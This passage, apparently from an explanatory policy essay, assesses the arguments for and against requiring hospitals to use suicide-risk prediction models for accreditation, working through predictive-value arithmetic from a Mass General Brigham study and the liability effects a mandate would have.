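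Supporters and opponents both make weak arguments. The Mass General Brigham models relied on clinicians' structured assessments, so they can't replace those assessments. A model that uses only coded data would not carry out a full review either, and would miss the death of Ruth's sister. Supporters also repeat the "5% reduction" in attempts from the 2021 REACH VET evaluation but leave out its caveats. Opponents warn that AI "hallucinates" up to 94% of the time, but that figure comes from a test of how AI search engines cite news articles. It doesn't apply to a regression that adds up diagnoses, which generates no text.

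The opponents' arithmetic is more relevant, but its 1% rate is too low for the patients in the Mass General Brigham study. In the study's emergency departments, 2.4% of patients attempted suicide within 90 days. At that rate, 18% of the imaginary model's flags would be correct. The study's emergency department models had an AUC of 0.76, which makes them much less accurate than the imaginary one. If such a model flagged about 70% of the patients who went on to attempt suicide and about 30% of the others, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

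That is enough to justify a further conversation with the patient, but not to require hospitals to own a model for accreditation. A mandate would also change the liability cases above, because a hospital without a model would violate an accreditation standard, and ignoring a flag would be easier to portray as negligence. Accreditors should at least wait for the results of the trial that is randomising whether emergency psychiatric clinicians see a risk score. In the meantime, they could require hospitals that already use such a model to assign every flag to a named person and to keep assessing patients who are not flagged.
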